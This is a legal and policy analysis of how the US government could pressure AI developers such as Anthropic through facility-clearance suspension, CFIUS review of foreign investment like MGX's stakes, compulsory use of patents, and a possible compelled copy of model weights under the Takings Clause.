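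DCSA can also "invalidate" a clearance, which works as a suspension. The company can't bid for or win new classified contracts, but it can continue existing ones if the agency that awarded them agrees. The provision on invalidation doesn't list grounds or require advance notice. Officials could therefore suspend a company in a day and still let it support a model that a military command needed. This gives the Pentagon a way to punish a supplier without immediately losing the product, which is hard to do with a supply-chain designation.

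The government can revoke personal clearances just as quickly. On 7 August 2026 a Pentagon spokesman announced on social media that Frank Kendall, air force secretary under President Biden, had lost his clearance, effective immediately. The Pentagon accused Kendall, a frequent critic of the administration, of disclosing classified details about Air Force One, but he denied it. According to Military Times' *Former Air Force secretary to join others in lawsuit against White House* (2026), his lawyer said ten days later that the post was still the only communication they had received from the department.

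Regaining a facility clearance can take much longer than losing one. After a revocation, a company might have to start from nothing, including finding a sponsor, and Anthropic's 18 months are a fair guide to how long that takes. DCSA could lift a suspension in a day, since it has already vetted the company, but the company can't count on that. Meanwhile, it may miss a bidding round and lose the work to a rival for years.

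Losing a facility clearance doesn't threaten a company's commercial revenue, because it needs no clearance to sell to the public, to other businesses or to agencies for unclassified work. Customers might not notice the loss unless officials announced it, since contractors aren't allowed to advertise their clearances. Anthropic could probably survive losing its classified work, but a specialist defence contractor might not.

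If a developer lost its clearance, a cleared cloud company might still be able to run its model on classified networks, as long as the developer's staff saw no classified information. But the developer's engineers would struggle to investigate a fault that appeared only in classified use, and losing their help would hurt the military too. Withdrawing a clearance also can't make a company retrain a model or stop a training run.

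### SentinelOne

The nearest precedent involving a technology company is President Trump's memorandum of 9 April 2025, *Addressing Risks from Chris Krebs and Government Censorship*. Krebs led the government's civilian cybersecurity agency until November 2020, when Trump fired him after he refused to endorse the false claim that Joe Biden had stolen the election. By 2025 he was a senior executive at SentinelOne, a cybersecurity company. The memorandum accused him of censoring conservatives and ordered agencies to revoke his clearance. It also ordered them to suspend the clearances of people at organisations associated with him, naming SentinelOne, while officials reviewed whether those clearances were "consistent with the national interest".

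The order suspended employees' personal clearances and did not mention a facility clearance. It set no deadline for the review and accused SentinelOne only of being associated with Krebs. In *An Official Statement in Response to the April 9, 2025 Executive Order* (2025), SentinelOne promised to cooperate and said that fewer than ten of its employees held clearances and that it expected no material effect on its business.

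That forecast seems to have been right. SentinelOne (2025) reported that revenue in the quarter ending three weeks after the order was 23 per cent higher than a year earlier, and Earnings Whispers gives growth of 20.2 per cent for the quarter to January 2026. But Krebs resigned a week after the order, so the White House had lost almost nothing by separating a critic from his employer. Other companies seem to have taken the order as a warning. Insurance Journal's *Cybersecurity Industry Falls Silent as Trump Turns Ire on SentinelOne* (2025) reported that the industry had gone mostly quiet. SentinelOne never challenged the order in court, where it would have had to address *Department of the Navy v. Egan*.

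### What *Egan* leaves to the courts

The navy denied Thomas Egan the clearance his navy job required because of criminal convictions he had not disclosed and a drinking problem he admitted, and then dismissed him. Egan appealed to the board that reviews dismissals of federal employees. In 1988 the Supreme Court held that the board could not reconsider the clearance decision unless Congress had clearly authorized it to. The Court reasoned that a clearance depends on a prediction about whether someone might betray a secret, and that such predictions are for the executive branch to make.

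How far *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) limits judicial review of security clearance decisions is still in dispute. Goldberg's *Security-Clearance Decisions and Constitutional Rights*, an essay in the Yale Law Journal's online forum, argues that the case was mainly about one employment statute, although the opinion also made broader statements about presidential power. Lower courts have relied heavily on those statements. In *Lee v. Garland* (2024), the D.C. Circuit ruled against an FBI employee who had lost his clearance, and then his job, after failing three polygraph tests. The government now cites that decision to argue that courts can't review clearance decisions even when someone claims a constitutional violation.

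Judges can still review some procedural matters. Tully Legal's *Court denies judicial review in security clearance revocation discrimination case* explains that a federal employee can complain if an agency gave no notice, reasons or chance to respond. In July 2026, another appeals court held that the CIA had to follow its own rules on dismissals even when the order came from the highest level, according to Law & Crime's *4th Circuit lectures DOJ while ruling in favor of CIA agents*. That case was about jobs, not clearances, but an AI company could make a similar argument if DCSA ignored its own regulations.

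A company's court challenge to a suspension would have little chance of success, because the regulation on facility clearances sets out hardly any procedure that DCSA could violate. A revocation is more open to challenge, since a judge could at least ask whether DCSA had found the company unable or unwilling to protect secrets. The government would answer, probably successfully, that judging a company's trustworthiness involves the same kind of prediction as judging a person's, so *Egan* should cover both.

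### The law firms and Mark Zaid

The most serious challenge to the government's reading of *Egan* came from four law firms whose clients or lawyers had opposed President Trump. In spring 2025 he issued orders against Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey that suspended their employees' clearances, restricted their access to federal buildings and threatened their clients' government contracts. All four sued and won, as Bloomberg Government's *Trump-Targeted Law Firms Seek to Extend Win Streak in DC Appeal* reports.

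The clearances were the hardest part of their case. When WilmerHale asked for emergency relief, the judge blocked other parts of the order but left the clearance suspensions in force because of *Lee*, according to *Executive Overreach and the Rule of Law in Trump II*, a Stanford Law Review symposium. The government later asked the D.C. Circuit to judge the orders section by section, so that it could keep some even if it lost on the rest (Law360's *Perkins Coie LLP v. DOJ, et al* summarises the request). An AI company that challenged a package of sanctions could likewise win on everything except its clearance.

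In March 2025, the administration revoked the security clearance of Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers. Zaid called it retribution for representing clients against the government. A judge ordered the clearance restored, and he had it back in January 2026. Law360's *Mark Zaid v. Executive Office of the President, et al* notes that the government complied while it appealed, but left open the possibility that the intelligence agencies would try again to revoke it.

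The D.C. Circuit heard the firms' and Zaid's cases together on 14 May 2026. The government's lawyers argue that nobody is entitled to a clearance, that the Constitution makes the president responsible for protecting secrets, and that judges have no good standard for deciding whom he should trust (Washington Examiner, *Judge overstepped by ordering Mark Zaid's security clearance restored*). These arguments have some merit, and a court cannot retrieve a secret once it has leaked. But the Justice Department's lawyer went much further, saying that courts could not review a revocation even if the reason was race, religion or a refusal to pay a $1 million bribe, according to Foretek (2026), *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal*.

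Three weeks earlier, the federal appeals court in Chicago had also ruled against a man who sued over his clearance, but it called *Egan* a "nonjurisdictional limit", as Bloomberg Law's *Former DHS Worker's Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* (2026) reports. On that view, judges have the power to hear such a case even if they must usually accept the security judgment in it.

Paul Clement, who argued for the firms, focused on the government's failure to assess each lawyer individually. He told the court that officials had given one Perkins Coie lawyer a clearance in February 2025 after an exhaustive personal review, then suspended it within weeks along with everyone else's at the firm (Texas Lawbook quotes the exchange). This is a clever argument because Clement can accept that judges should defer to predictions about a person and still object that nobody made one. The judges also asked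 the government about the difference between national security and the "national interest", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Law Firm Targeting Over Security Queried by Judges*. "National interest", which also appears in the SentinelOne memorandum, is broad enough to include suspensions motivated by a grudge.

The D.C. Circuit had apparently not ruled by 19 November, when Clement said he could imagine the administration going to the Supreme Court, especially if the judges were divided (Simson (2026), in *Law Firm Exec Order Case Could Go To High Court*).

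If the government wins on its broadest argument, an AI company that loses its clearance will have no remedy in court, even if it can prove that officials wanted to punish it for its opinions. If the firms win on Clement's argument, the company will be protected against a presidential order that suspends all its employees' clearances overnight, as happened at SentinelOne. But DCSA could then assess the company, record its security reasons and suspend the clearance again. If only the company's relations with the White House had changed, its best evidence would be DCSA's own earlier decision to clear it. Most courts applying *Egan* have been unwilling to consider such evidence.

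## Review of foreign investment

A foreign fund that buys into an AI company may also have to deal with the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), even if the company does no classified work. The treasury secretary chairs the committee, whose members include the Pentagon and the Commerce Department, the two departments that took action against Anthropic in 2026. CFIUS reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for national-security risks, and it can attach conditions to a purchase or ask the president to forbid it. Its powers come from section 721 of the DPA. The Congressional Research Service lists that section among the few provisions that don't expire, so CFIUS would keep working if Congress let the rest of the Act lapse.

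### Which investments CFIUS can review

CFIUS can review any deal that could give a foreign investor control of an American business. Control means the power to decide important matters, such as whether to sell the company's main assets. The rules set no minimum ownership percentage for control, so a minority shareholder with enough special rights may have it.

In 2018 Congress let the committee review some foreign investments that don't give the investor control. *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020), published in the Federal Register, applies this to investments in businesses that deal with critical technology, critical infrastructure or Americans' sensitive personal data. The investor must also gain some influence or access. According to the law firm Carter Ledyard & Milburn, it is enough to see nonpublic technical information, nominate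 a director or board observer, or take part in important decisions about the technology or data other than by voting shares.

If a Gulf fund pays $500 million for non-voting shares in a frontier developer and receives only financial reports, CFIUS has no jurisdiction over the purchase. If the fund can also send an observer to board meetings, CFIUS can review the purchase, however small the stake. Gaining the observer seat two years later can also trigger a review.

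This assumes that the developer is a kind of business the rules cover. The Congressional Research Service's *CFIUS* describes the technology category as companies that design, test, make or develop critical technologies, which are mostly items on the export-control lists. Now that Commerce has removed its entry for model weights, an ordinary commercial model may not count as a critical technology. But a company also qualifies if it collects identifiable data about more than a million people's health, and the maker of a popular chatbot almost certainly does, since users ask about their symptoms.

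Filing is usually voluntary. It is compulsory for some investments in critical technology. It is also compulsory when an investor at least 49 per cent held by a foreign government buys at least 25 per cent of the votes in one of these sensitive businesses. Most of the known stakes that foreign funds hold in the leading AI companies are far below 25 per cent.

### Stages and time limits

The parties can submit a short declaration, which CFIUS must answer within 30 days, or a full notice. A notice starts a review of up to 45 days. If officials need longer, they can open an investigation of up to 45 more days, and they can add 15 days in extraordinary circumstances. The president then has 15 days to decide on any deal that CFIUS refers to him. The full notice process can therefore take 105 days, or 120 with the extension.

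In practice the process can take longer. The parties may withdraw a notice and refile it, which restarts the clock, and they often do so to avoid a referral to the president. National Law Review's *CFIUS Releases 2025 Annual Report* counts 207 notices in 2025, of which 114 went to an investigation and 51 were withdrawn and later refiled. Lapses in government funding also stop the clock. According to CFIUS's annual report, published in August 2026, such lapses held up its 2025 cases for more than 120 days in total.

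A CFIUS review is slow compared with the export-control letter of June, but the delay suits the government because the company is waiting for money. The parties to a voluntary filing can close their deal before CFIUS decides, but few investors want to pay for shares they may have to sell. CFIUS can also suspend a pending deal during its review.

### Conditions, penalties and forced sales

If CFIUS finds a risk it thinks it can manage, it negotiates a mitigation agreement, a contract in which the parties accept security conditions. For an AI company, the conditions might require the parties to keep the investor's staff away from model weights, have American citizens run security, and pay for an outside auditor. According to Mondaq's *CFIUS Annual Report To Congress, CY 2025*, CFIUS imposed such measures on about 12 per cent of the notices filed in 2025, down from 18 per cent in 2023, and was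 monitoring 234 agreements and conditions at the end of the year. The decline isn't necessarily good for investors, since seven deals collapsed in 2025 after CFIUS found no adequate conditions or the parties rejected those it offered.

A company that breaks an agreement can face a penalty of $5 million per violation or the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. In 2024 CFIUS disclosed a $60 million penalty against T-Mobile for failing to prevent and promptly report unauthorised access to data. Mondaq's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* found no penalties for 2025.

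CFIUS can also review a deal that nobody notified it about, with no time limit. In 2025 it considered thousands of such deals, investigated 90, opened inquiries into 62 and asked for nine filings. That July President Trump ordered Suirui, a Chinese company, to sell Jupiter Systems, an American maker of video-display equipment it had bought in 2020. In January 2026 he ordered HieFo, which a Chinese citizen controlled, to give up chip assets it had bought from the American company Emcore for about $3 million. A company can protect itself by filing, because CFIUS normally can't reopen a deal it has cleared unless someone lied to it or broke a mitigation agreement.

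### Foreign money in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI

Frontier developers pay for computing power partly by selling new shares to investors in financing rounds, and foreign governments' funds have joined many of these rounds. The most prominent is MGX of Abu Dhabi, which owns stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (Semafor, *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic*, 2026). MGX put more money into OpenAI at a valuation of $300 billion, according to The National's *Sheikh Tahnoon chairs MGX board meeting and reviews OpenAI and Altera deals* (2025). In January 2026 it joined Qatar's sovereign fund in xAI's $20 billion round (Bloomberg, *Musk’s xAI Closed $20 Billion Funding With Nvidia Backing*, 2026). EnterpriseAM lists MGX among the leaders of Anthropic's $30 billion round soon afterwards, and MGX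 then backed the company's $65 billion round.

There's apparently no public evidence that CFIUS reviewed or delayed any of these investments. That isn't conclusive, because the law requires CFIUS to keep filings confidential.

The government has good reason to review such investors. A fund whose chairman runs a foreign state's security policy could learn a lot from a board seat, including when a model will be ready and how well the company guards its weights. G42, the Emirati company that helped found MGX, used equipment from China's Huawei until it agreed to remove it under American pressure. A mitigation agreement that kept technical information from the fund would address that risk without blocking the investment.

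A company in a dispute with Washington would worry that officials could punish it by opening an investigation in the middle of a funding round, asking for more documents and taking all the time the deadlines allow. They would not have to prove anything to a judge. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its positions on AI policy could bring "disproportionate regulatory action", according to CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing*.

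The damage would depend on how much of the round came from foreign investors. Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic's $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) reported that in February 2026 MGX was discussing an investment of hundreds of millions of dollars in an Anthropic round of more than $20 billion. On those figures, a delay to MGX's payment would have held up less than a twentieth of the money. The American investors could have paid on time, since CFIUS has no power over them, and Anthropic could have offered MGX's shares to someone else. OpenAI is more exposed because SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, owned about 11 per cent of it at the end of 2025 after investing roughly $30 billion, and few American investors could quickly replace a backer of that size.

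Anthropic also has time to wait. It held $112.4 billion in cash at the end of June 2026, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, and spent almost $9 billion on computing in the first half of the year. But its commitments to SpaceX, Amazon and Google alone could reach $380 billion, so it may need investors again if its revenue grows more slowly than it expects. The stock-market listing it filed for would let it raise money from the public, which would make foreign funds less important. Ordinary foreign buyers of listed shares are outside CFIUS's jurisdiction because they get no special rights.

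Anthropic's share structure would also make it hard for a foreign investor to gain control of the company. The founders' company will hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, and strategic partners mostly hold shares without votes, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. CFIUS could review an investment that did not give control only if the investor had access to technical information, a role on the board or a say in important decisions, and Anthropic can refuse to grant any of these. CFIUS cannot review a funding round with only American investors.

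Even when CFIUS has jurisdiction, it may address only the risks that the foreign investment creates. It could lawfully make approval conditional on Anthropic keeping MGX away from Claude's weights, but not on Anthropic accepting the Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause, because Anthropic's refusal of that clause has nothing to do with MGX. But a company desperate for money might accept such a condition, and then nobody would challenge it. Buyers may also concede a lot. Nippon Steel completed its purchase of U.S. Steel in 2025 only after granting the US government a special share in U.S. Steel.

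### What a court can review

The statute bars courts from reviewing the president's decision to block a deal or the security findings behind it. A company can still challenge the procedure, as the D.C. Circuit held in *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Inv. in U.S.* (2014).

In March 2012 Ralls, a Delaware company with two Chinese owners, bought four wind-farm projects in Oregon, near a navy training range, and notified CFIUS only afterwards. On 28 September President Obama ordered it to sell them, as Squire Patton Boggs' *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) recounts. Neither he nor CFIUS had shown Ralls the evidence. In *Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States*, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that she could hear Ralls's due-process claim despite the bar on judicial review, but dismissed it. She thought Ralls had lost no protected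 interest and had in any case received enough process.

The D.C. Circuit reversed the district judge in July 2014. Judge Henderson, who dissented in Anthropic's favour twelve years later, wrote that Ralls had acquired property when it closed the purchase and that the Constitution protected it. The government therefore owed Ralls the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it, according to Hunton's *DC Circuit Finds Buyers in Transactions Under Exon-Florio Review Are Entitled to*. The ruling came 655 days after the president's order and gave Ralls only a fairer hearing. Ralls settled in 2015 and gave up the wind farms.

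This precedent would protect an AI company awaiting foreign investment less than it protected Ralls. Ralls already owned the property, whereas most parties notify CFIUS before closing, when their rights still depend on approval. Debevoise & Plimpton's *CFIUS Review Requires Due Process* (2014) describes the decision's effect on most deals as unclear for this reason. The AI company's claim would be even weaker than its investor's, because the company has only a contract that may never take effect.

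The U.S. Steel case might have settled more. President Biden blocked Nippon Steel's $14.9 billion purchase on 3 January 2025, and both companies petitioned the D.C. Circuit three days later. They argued that Biden had promised to keep U.S. Steel American while seeking the steelworkers' votes, and that the CFIUS review that followed was a sham. An AI company whose foreign investor ran into trouble soon after a public quarrel with the White House could make the same argument. But President Trump ordered a new review in April and allowed the purchase in June, so the court never ruled. (ByteDance's 2020 petition over TikTok also went years without a decision.)

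It remains open whether a president who has decided in advance denies the parties due process. The government would argue that Congress gave the decision to an elected politician and shielded it from judicial review so that he could use his own judgment. The companies would reply that *Ralls* makes little sense if officials can hand over the evidence and then ignore the companies' response. The companies' argument seems stronger, at least against CFIUS itself, but a financing round would probably fail long before they won. A company would do better to drop the investor's special rights or replace the investor with an American one.

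### British and European screening

British ministers have a wider power over their own AI companies, because the National Security and Investment Act 2021 applies to British buyers as well as foreign ones. A buyer must get approval before taking more than 25 per cent of a company in sensitive sectors, including AI, and a deal that goes ahead without approval is legally void. Ministers can also call in for review smaller stakes that give the buyer "material influence", and purchases of assets, which could include a model's weights. They can usually do this up to five years after the deal. A full assessment can take 105 working days, or about five months, and longer if the buyer agrees.

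In July 2021 Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese parent, took full ownership of Newport Wafer Fab, a chip factory in Wales. The Act took effect the following January, but it let ministers act on earlier deals, and in November 2022 they ordered Nexperia to sell at least 86 per cent of the factory. An American company, Vishay, bought it for $177 million. British courts will probably give ministers a good deal of freedom under the Act. In 2024 the High Court rejected the first challenge to a forced sale, which concerned a broadband company with Russian-linked owners.

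In the European Union, national governments decide whether to allow foreign investments, and the European Commission can only give an opinion. The existing regulation, from 2019, doesn't require countries to screen investments. In December 2025, negotiators for the Council and the European Parliament agreed on a revision that would require every member state to screen foreign investment in sensitive fields, including AI and semiconductors. Member states would have 18 months to prepare after it entered into force. The revision would also cover investments by European companies under foreign control, but not an investment like the one that ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, made in the French AI developer Mistral in 2025, which is Europe's nearest equivalent to a funding round with only American investors.

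European governments can also stop a deal without prohibiting it. GlobalWafers, a Taiwanese company, offered €4.35 billion for Siltronic, a German maker of silicon wafers for chips. The offer expired on 31 January 2022, more than a year after GlobalWafers announced the takeover, because the German economy ministry hadn't finished its review. The ministry said it needed more time to study the conditions that Chinese competition officials had attached to their approval ten days before the offer expired. GlobalWafers therefore had no prohibition to challenge.

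## Compulsory use of patents, trade secrets and weights

An investment review can delay investment in an AI company, but it doesn't give the government any of the company's technology. If the Pentagon wanted to run Claude without Anthropic, it would need the model's weights, the software that runs them and probably some people who understand both. The government can easily use a patented invention without the owner's consent, but it has much weaker powers to obtain secrets, which are most of what a frontier AI company owns.

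### What an AI company owns

A patent gives its owner exclusive rights to an invention for about twenty years, in return for publishing how it works. AI companies can patent some techniques. But Musser (2026) explains in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that the invention has to be specific, and that a new algorithm or model design may count only as an unpatentable abstract idea. Musser thinks progress in AI comes mainly from better data, more computing power and accumulated know-how, which can rarely be patented.

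Copyright protects code that people write, such as the programs that train a model and serve it to customers. The US Copyright Office holds that nobody can copyright what an AI produces, so a company whose models write much of its code may have no copyright in that part. Musser argues that weights have no copyright either, because a mathematical process produces them without a human author.

Trade-secret law protects information that is valuable because competitors don't have it, as long as the owner takes care to keep it secret. It covers weights, training methods and choices about data, but the protection ends once the information becomes public.

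The company's staff also have a good deal of unwritten know-how. The government can't force researchers to work for it without reviving the military draft, and it would struggle to repair or improve a copied model without their help.

### Using a patent without permission

Suppose Anthropic held a patent on a method for making models answer faster, and the Pentagon wanted a contractor to build that method into a military system. Under section 1498 of title 28 of the U.S. Code (*Patent and copyright cases*), the contractor could start work immediately, without Anthropic's permission or a finding about national security. Anthropic could not get an injunction, and its only remedy would be to sue the government in the Court of Federal Claims for "reasonable and entire compensation". It could not sue the contractor if the government had authorized or consented to the work.

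Patent owners depend on this statute because, as Musser notes, a federal appeals court held in 2006 that they can't bring a constitutional claim when the government infringes a patent. The statute also lets individual inventors, nonprofits and companies with no more than 500 employees recover their legal costs in some cases, but a frontier developer is too big to qualify.

Section 1498 treats copyright in much the same way, so the government could let a contractor copy Anthropic's code and pay later. But the contractor would need to have the code. Anyone can read a patent and build the invention from it, whereas Anthropic keeps its code and weights on guarded servers. Section 1498 doesn't mention trade secrets, and it gives the government no power to make a company hand anything over.

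If officials authorized a cloud company that already stores the weights to run Anthropic's software for the military, section 1498 would protect the company from a copyright claim, but not from a claim that it had broken its contract or misused a trade secret. The company would therefore want an order under some other statute before it used the weights.

### The price of Cipro

The government can also use this power as a threat. In October 2001, after letters containing anthrax had begun killing people, the US government wanted a large stockpile of the antibiotic Cipro, whose patent the German company Bayer held. The health secretary, Tommy Thompson, at first said he had no legal authority to let other companies make it. The campaigners Ralph Nader and James Love wrote to him that he was wrong (letter reproduced in CBG Network, 2001).

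On 23 October Thompson told members of Congress that he would seek to strip Bayer of the patent unless it gave the government a substantial discount, according to BioCentury's *Bayer to sell U.S. discounted Cipro* (2001). Bayer agreed to a deal within about a day. Thompson's department, HHS (2001), announced that it would buy 100 million tablets at 95 cents each instead of $1.77, with options to buy more at 85 and then 75 cents. The department saved $82 million on the first order without using the patent or going to court.

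The threat worked because other manufacturers could make the same pill, and Bayer risked losing the sale and having to sue for compensation. Bayer still got a higher price than three generic drug makers, which said they could sell copies for about 40 cents, according to KFF Health News' *HHS to Buy Cipro at Two Different Prices, Raising Concerns of Overpayment*.

A similar threat against an AI company's patents would give the government much less leverage, because no contractor could recreate a model like Claude from them. The closest equivalent to a generic drug is a competitor's model. When xAI and others accepted the Pentagon's terms in February, they weakened Anthropic's bargaining position much as the generic manufacturers had weakened Bayer's, although Anthropic still refused them.

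### March-in rights and secrecy orders

The government has extra rights over inventions it paid for. Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, a company or university can usually keep the patent on an invention it made with federal research money, but the agency that funded the work can "march in" and make the owner license it to others. The agency needs one of four grounds, such as the owner's failure to put the invention to practical use or an unmet need for health or safety. On two of the four, the order takes effect only after the owner has exhausted its appeals. No agency used the power in the Act's first four decades. In August 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened to use it against Harvard during a much wider dispute between the university and the administration.

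Frontier companies develop their models mostly with private money, so march-in rights cover little of what they own. The Pentagon's 2025 agreement with Anthropic might have produced a few eligible inventions, depending on its terms. Even then, a march-in order would give other companies a licence to use those inventions, but it wouldn't give them Claude's weights.

Secrecy orders have an even smaller effect. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the patent office, usually at the request of a defence agency, keep a patent application secret and withhold the patent. An applicant who publishes anyway can go to prison for up to two years. Under *35 USC 183*, the owner can claim compensation for the damage and for any use the government makes of what the application disclosed. An order could stop a company from publishing a technique, or from selling a product that reveals it. But the government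 learns only what the company put in the application, and a company that keeps its best methods secret has no reason to file one.

### What could authorize taking the weights

No statute in force clearly authorizes an order to hand over weights. The DPA, the most likely candidate, mainly governs a company's output, and IEEPA requires a foreign interest in the property. The general condemnation laws let agencies take land for public buildings and similar uses. The laws on seizing whole plants raise separate questions.

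Congress could pass a new statute, but it would have to provide for payment. Musser recounts that in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down the whole of a Massachusetts law requiring tobacco companies to disclose their ingredients, because it offered them no compensation. A federal pesticide law survived in the Supreme Court partly because it sent disputes over the value of companies' data to arbitration. An AI statute with a similar scheme would be harder to overturn, and the company might be paid sooner.

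Without new legislation, the Pentagon could try to train an imitation of a model it already uses on that model's answers. Trade-secret law generally permits reverse engineering, so the developer would have to rely on its contract, and courts normally remedy a breach of contract by the government with money rather than an order to stop. The imitation would probably be weaker than the original, and the Pentagon would need broad access to the original during training.

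The Trade Secrets Act would also restrict how officials who obtained the weights could share them. It makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose a company's secrets without legal authority, and it applies to decisions by agency heads as well as to leaks. Giving Claude's weights to a defence contractor for retraining might therefore require legal authority beyond that used to take them.

### Would a copy be a taking?

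The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property. In *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property under the clause. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data that it submitted to the Environmental Protection Agency to register its pesticides. Congress later let the agency use such data to assess competitors' products and disclose much of it to the public.

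The result depended on when Monsanto submitted the data. From October 1972 to September 1978, the law guaranteed that trade secrets would be kept confidential, so using or disclosing them in breach of that guarantee could be a taking. Monsanto had no claim for data submitted after September 1978, because it knew the new rules and chose to submit the data in return for the right to sell pesticides. It also had no claim for data submitted before October 1972, since the law did not yet guarantee secrecy and companies in such a heavily regulated industry could expect disclosure. Justice O'Connor found this last step puzzling, because the industry was just as regulated after 1972 as before.

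Two later cases protect owners more strongly against physical appropriation. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court held that the government could not make raisin growers surrender part of their crop without paying, even though they kept a claim to some of the proceeds. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), California had let union organizers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The Court called this a taking because the farmers had lost the right to keep people out, even though they kept their land and its use. When the government physically appropriates property or invades it like this, courts don't weigh how much the owner lost before finding a taking.

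When the government only restricts how an owner uses property, courts use the test from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978) to decide whether the restriction is a taking. Judges consider the restriction's economic impact, the owner's reasonable expectations when it invested, and the character of the government's action. In that case, the city had stopped the owner of Grand Central Terminal from building a tower on top of it. The owner lost because it could still run the station profitably. An order suspending a model for a few weeks would probably not be a taking, for similar reasons, and the government could also argue that it sometimes owes nothing for emergency measures.

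A compelled copy of the weights does not fit neatly into either group. If Anthropic had to surrender a hard drive, *Horne* would clearly apply, but a court might say that the government had taken only a drive worth a few hundred dollars. If Anthropic sent the file over a network, it would not lose any physical object.

The nearest precedent is the D.C. Circuit's *Valancourt Books, LLC v. Merrick Garland* (2023). The Copyright Office had demanded that a small publisher hand over free copies of its books or face fines. The court held this was a taking, even though the publisher printed books on demand and could easily replace them. But according to IP Update's *It's a Taking*, the judges considered only the demand for physical copies, not the office's offer to accept electronic ones. The U.S. Department of Justice (2024) decided not to ask the Supreme Court to review the case, so the question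 about electronic copies remains open.

*Monsanto* is therefore the best guide, since it concerned information. The government would argue that Anthropic could still sell Claude as before, and that the Pentagon would keep the weights secret from competitors. Anthropic would answer that a trade secret's value lies in keeping others from using it. The Court accepted that argument in *Monsanto*, and considered it irrelevant that Monsanto could still use its own data after disclosure. Anthropic has the better case on whether there was a taking, because it would be forced to hand over the weights and would get nothing in return. The government's points would matter more to how much compensation it owed.

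Anthropic could also identify exactly what it was losing, since a closely guarded file of weights is about as specific as a trade secret can be. In March 2026, a federal judge refused xAI's request to block a California law requiring developers to disclose information about their training data, partly because xAI had not shown that the law threatened any particular trade secret. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* describes the takings claim as "too abstract". xAI has appealed.

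Congress could weaken takings claims by requiring developers to deposit their weights with an agency before they release a model. Under *Monsanto*, a company that released a new model after such a law took effect would have accepted the condition. The company could cite *Horne*, in which the Court rejected the government's argument that growers had accepted the raisin programme by selling raisins. The Court said that selling raisins is not a special benefit for which the government can demand property, and distinguished *Monsanto* because pesticides are dangerous and raisins are not. Given what officials said about Fable 5 in June, government lawyers would compare a frontier model to a pesticide.

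### What a copy might be worth

If a court found a taking, it would still have to set a price, which it could do in several ways. Suppose the Pentagon takes a copy of a model for its own use, and the model will be out of date in two years. All the figures in the table are invented.

| Measure | Assumptions | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Development cost | The company spent this much on computing, data and staff, including failed training runs | $4 billion |
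| Lost licence income | The Pentagon would have paid $300 million a year for two years, half of which the company would have spent on serving the model | $300 million |
| Lost exclusivity | The company expects $20 billion in profit from other customers, and the extra copy adds a 10 per cent chance of a leak that would destroy half of it | $1 billion |

Development cost is the easiest of these to prove, but it is a poor measure of the loss, because the company still has the model and can recover its investment from other customers. The government would prefer to pay for lost licence income, as if the seizure were a sale made without the seller's consent. The company would also claim for lost exclusivity. If the government gave the weights to a contractor that competed with the company, the damage to the company's other business would be much more likely. On the same figures, if losing half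 the profit were certain, the loss would be worth $10 billion.

Recent software cases suggest that judges will be cautious about compensation. These were copyright cases under section 1498, but that section has its roots in the government's power to take property. In *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. United States* (Federal Circuit, 2025), the navy had made a graphics program available on more than 429,000 computers without controlling its use as agreed. The developer asked for $85.9 million and got $154,400, plus compensation for the delay. The court measured the developer's loss rather than the navy's gain, and asked what licence the two sides would have agreed on before the infringement began. By that approach, an AI company whose model helped win a war would not be paid a share of what the government gained.

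The price also depends on whether other suppliers offer a substitute. The Federal Circuit's *4DD Holdings, LLC v. United States* (2026) decision concerned software for combining military health records, which a contractor had copied thousands of times without permission. The developer sought more than $5 billion. The trial judge awarded $12.7 million, partly because a cheaper program could do at least some of the same work, which would have weakened the developer's bargaining position. The government would make the same argument about Claude, citing the rival models it already buys. Anthropic could cite Hegseth's praise for Claude in response.

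The appeals court set aside the award in July because the trial judge had considered the Pentagon's later decision to abandon the software, which nobody could have foreseen during the imagined negotiation. This rule could help an AI company whose model the Pentagon took and then hardly used, because the court would have to consider what the Pentagon expected to do with the model when it took the copy. Still, the law firm Wiley Rein warns software companies in *Federal Circuit Vacates $12.7M Software Infringement Award Against Government* (2026) that the government is often well placed to win such imagined negotiations.

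Both developers claimed mostly for copies that nobody used, so a developer should get more for a model that thousands of officers relied on every day. But Anthropic might truthfully say that it would never have sold its weights to the Pentagon on any terms. A court would still have to set a price for a hypothetical sale, with almost no real sales of frontier weights to guide it.

### Compensation later or an injunction now

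Bitmanagement sued in July 2016 and lost its final appeal eight and a half years later. The *4DD* case began in August 2015, and the amount was still undecided when the appeals court sent the case back in July 2026. An AI company that won a similar claim would probably be paid for a model it had long since retired.

The Takings Clause doesn't usually stop the government from acting before it pays compensation. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court refused to block the pesticide law because the company could sue for compensation afterwards. If Congress clearly authorized the Pentagon to take a copy of the weights, the clause would require the government to pay for the copy but wouldn't let the company refuse. The government spends about a trillion dollars a year on defence, so it might be able to afford even the largest sum in the example.

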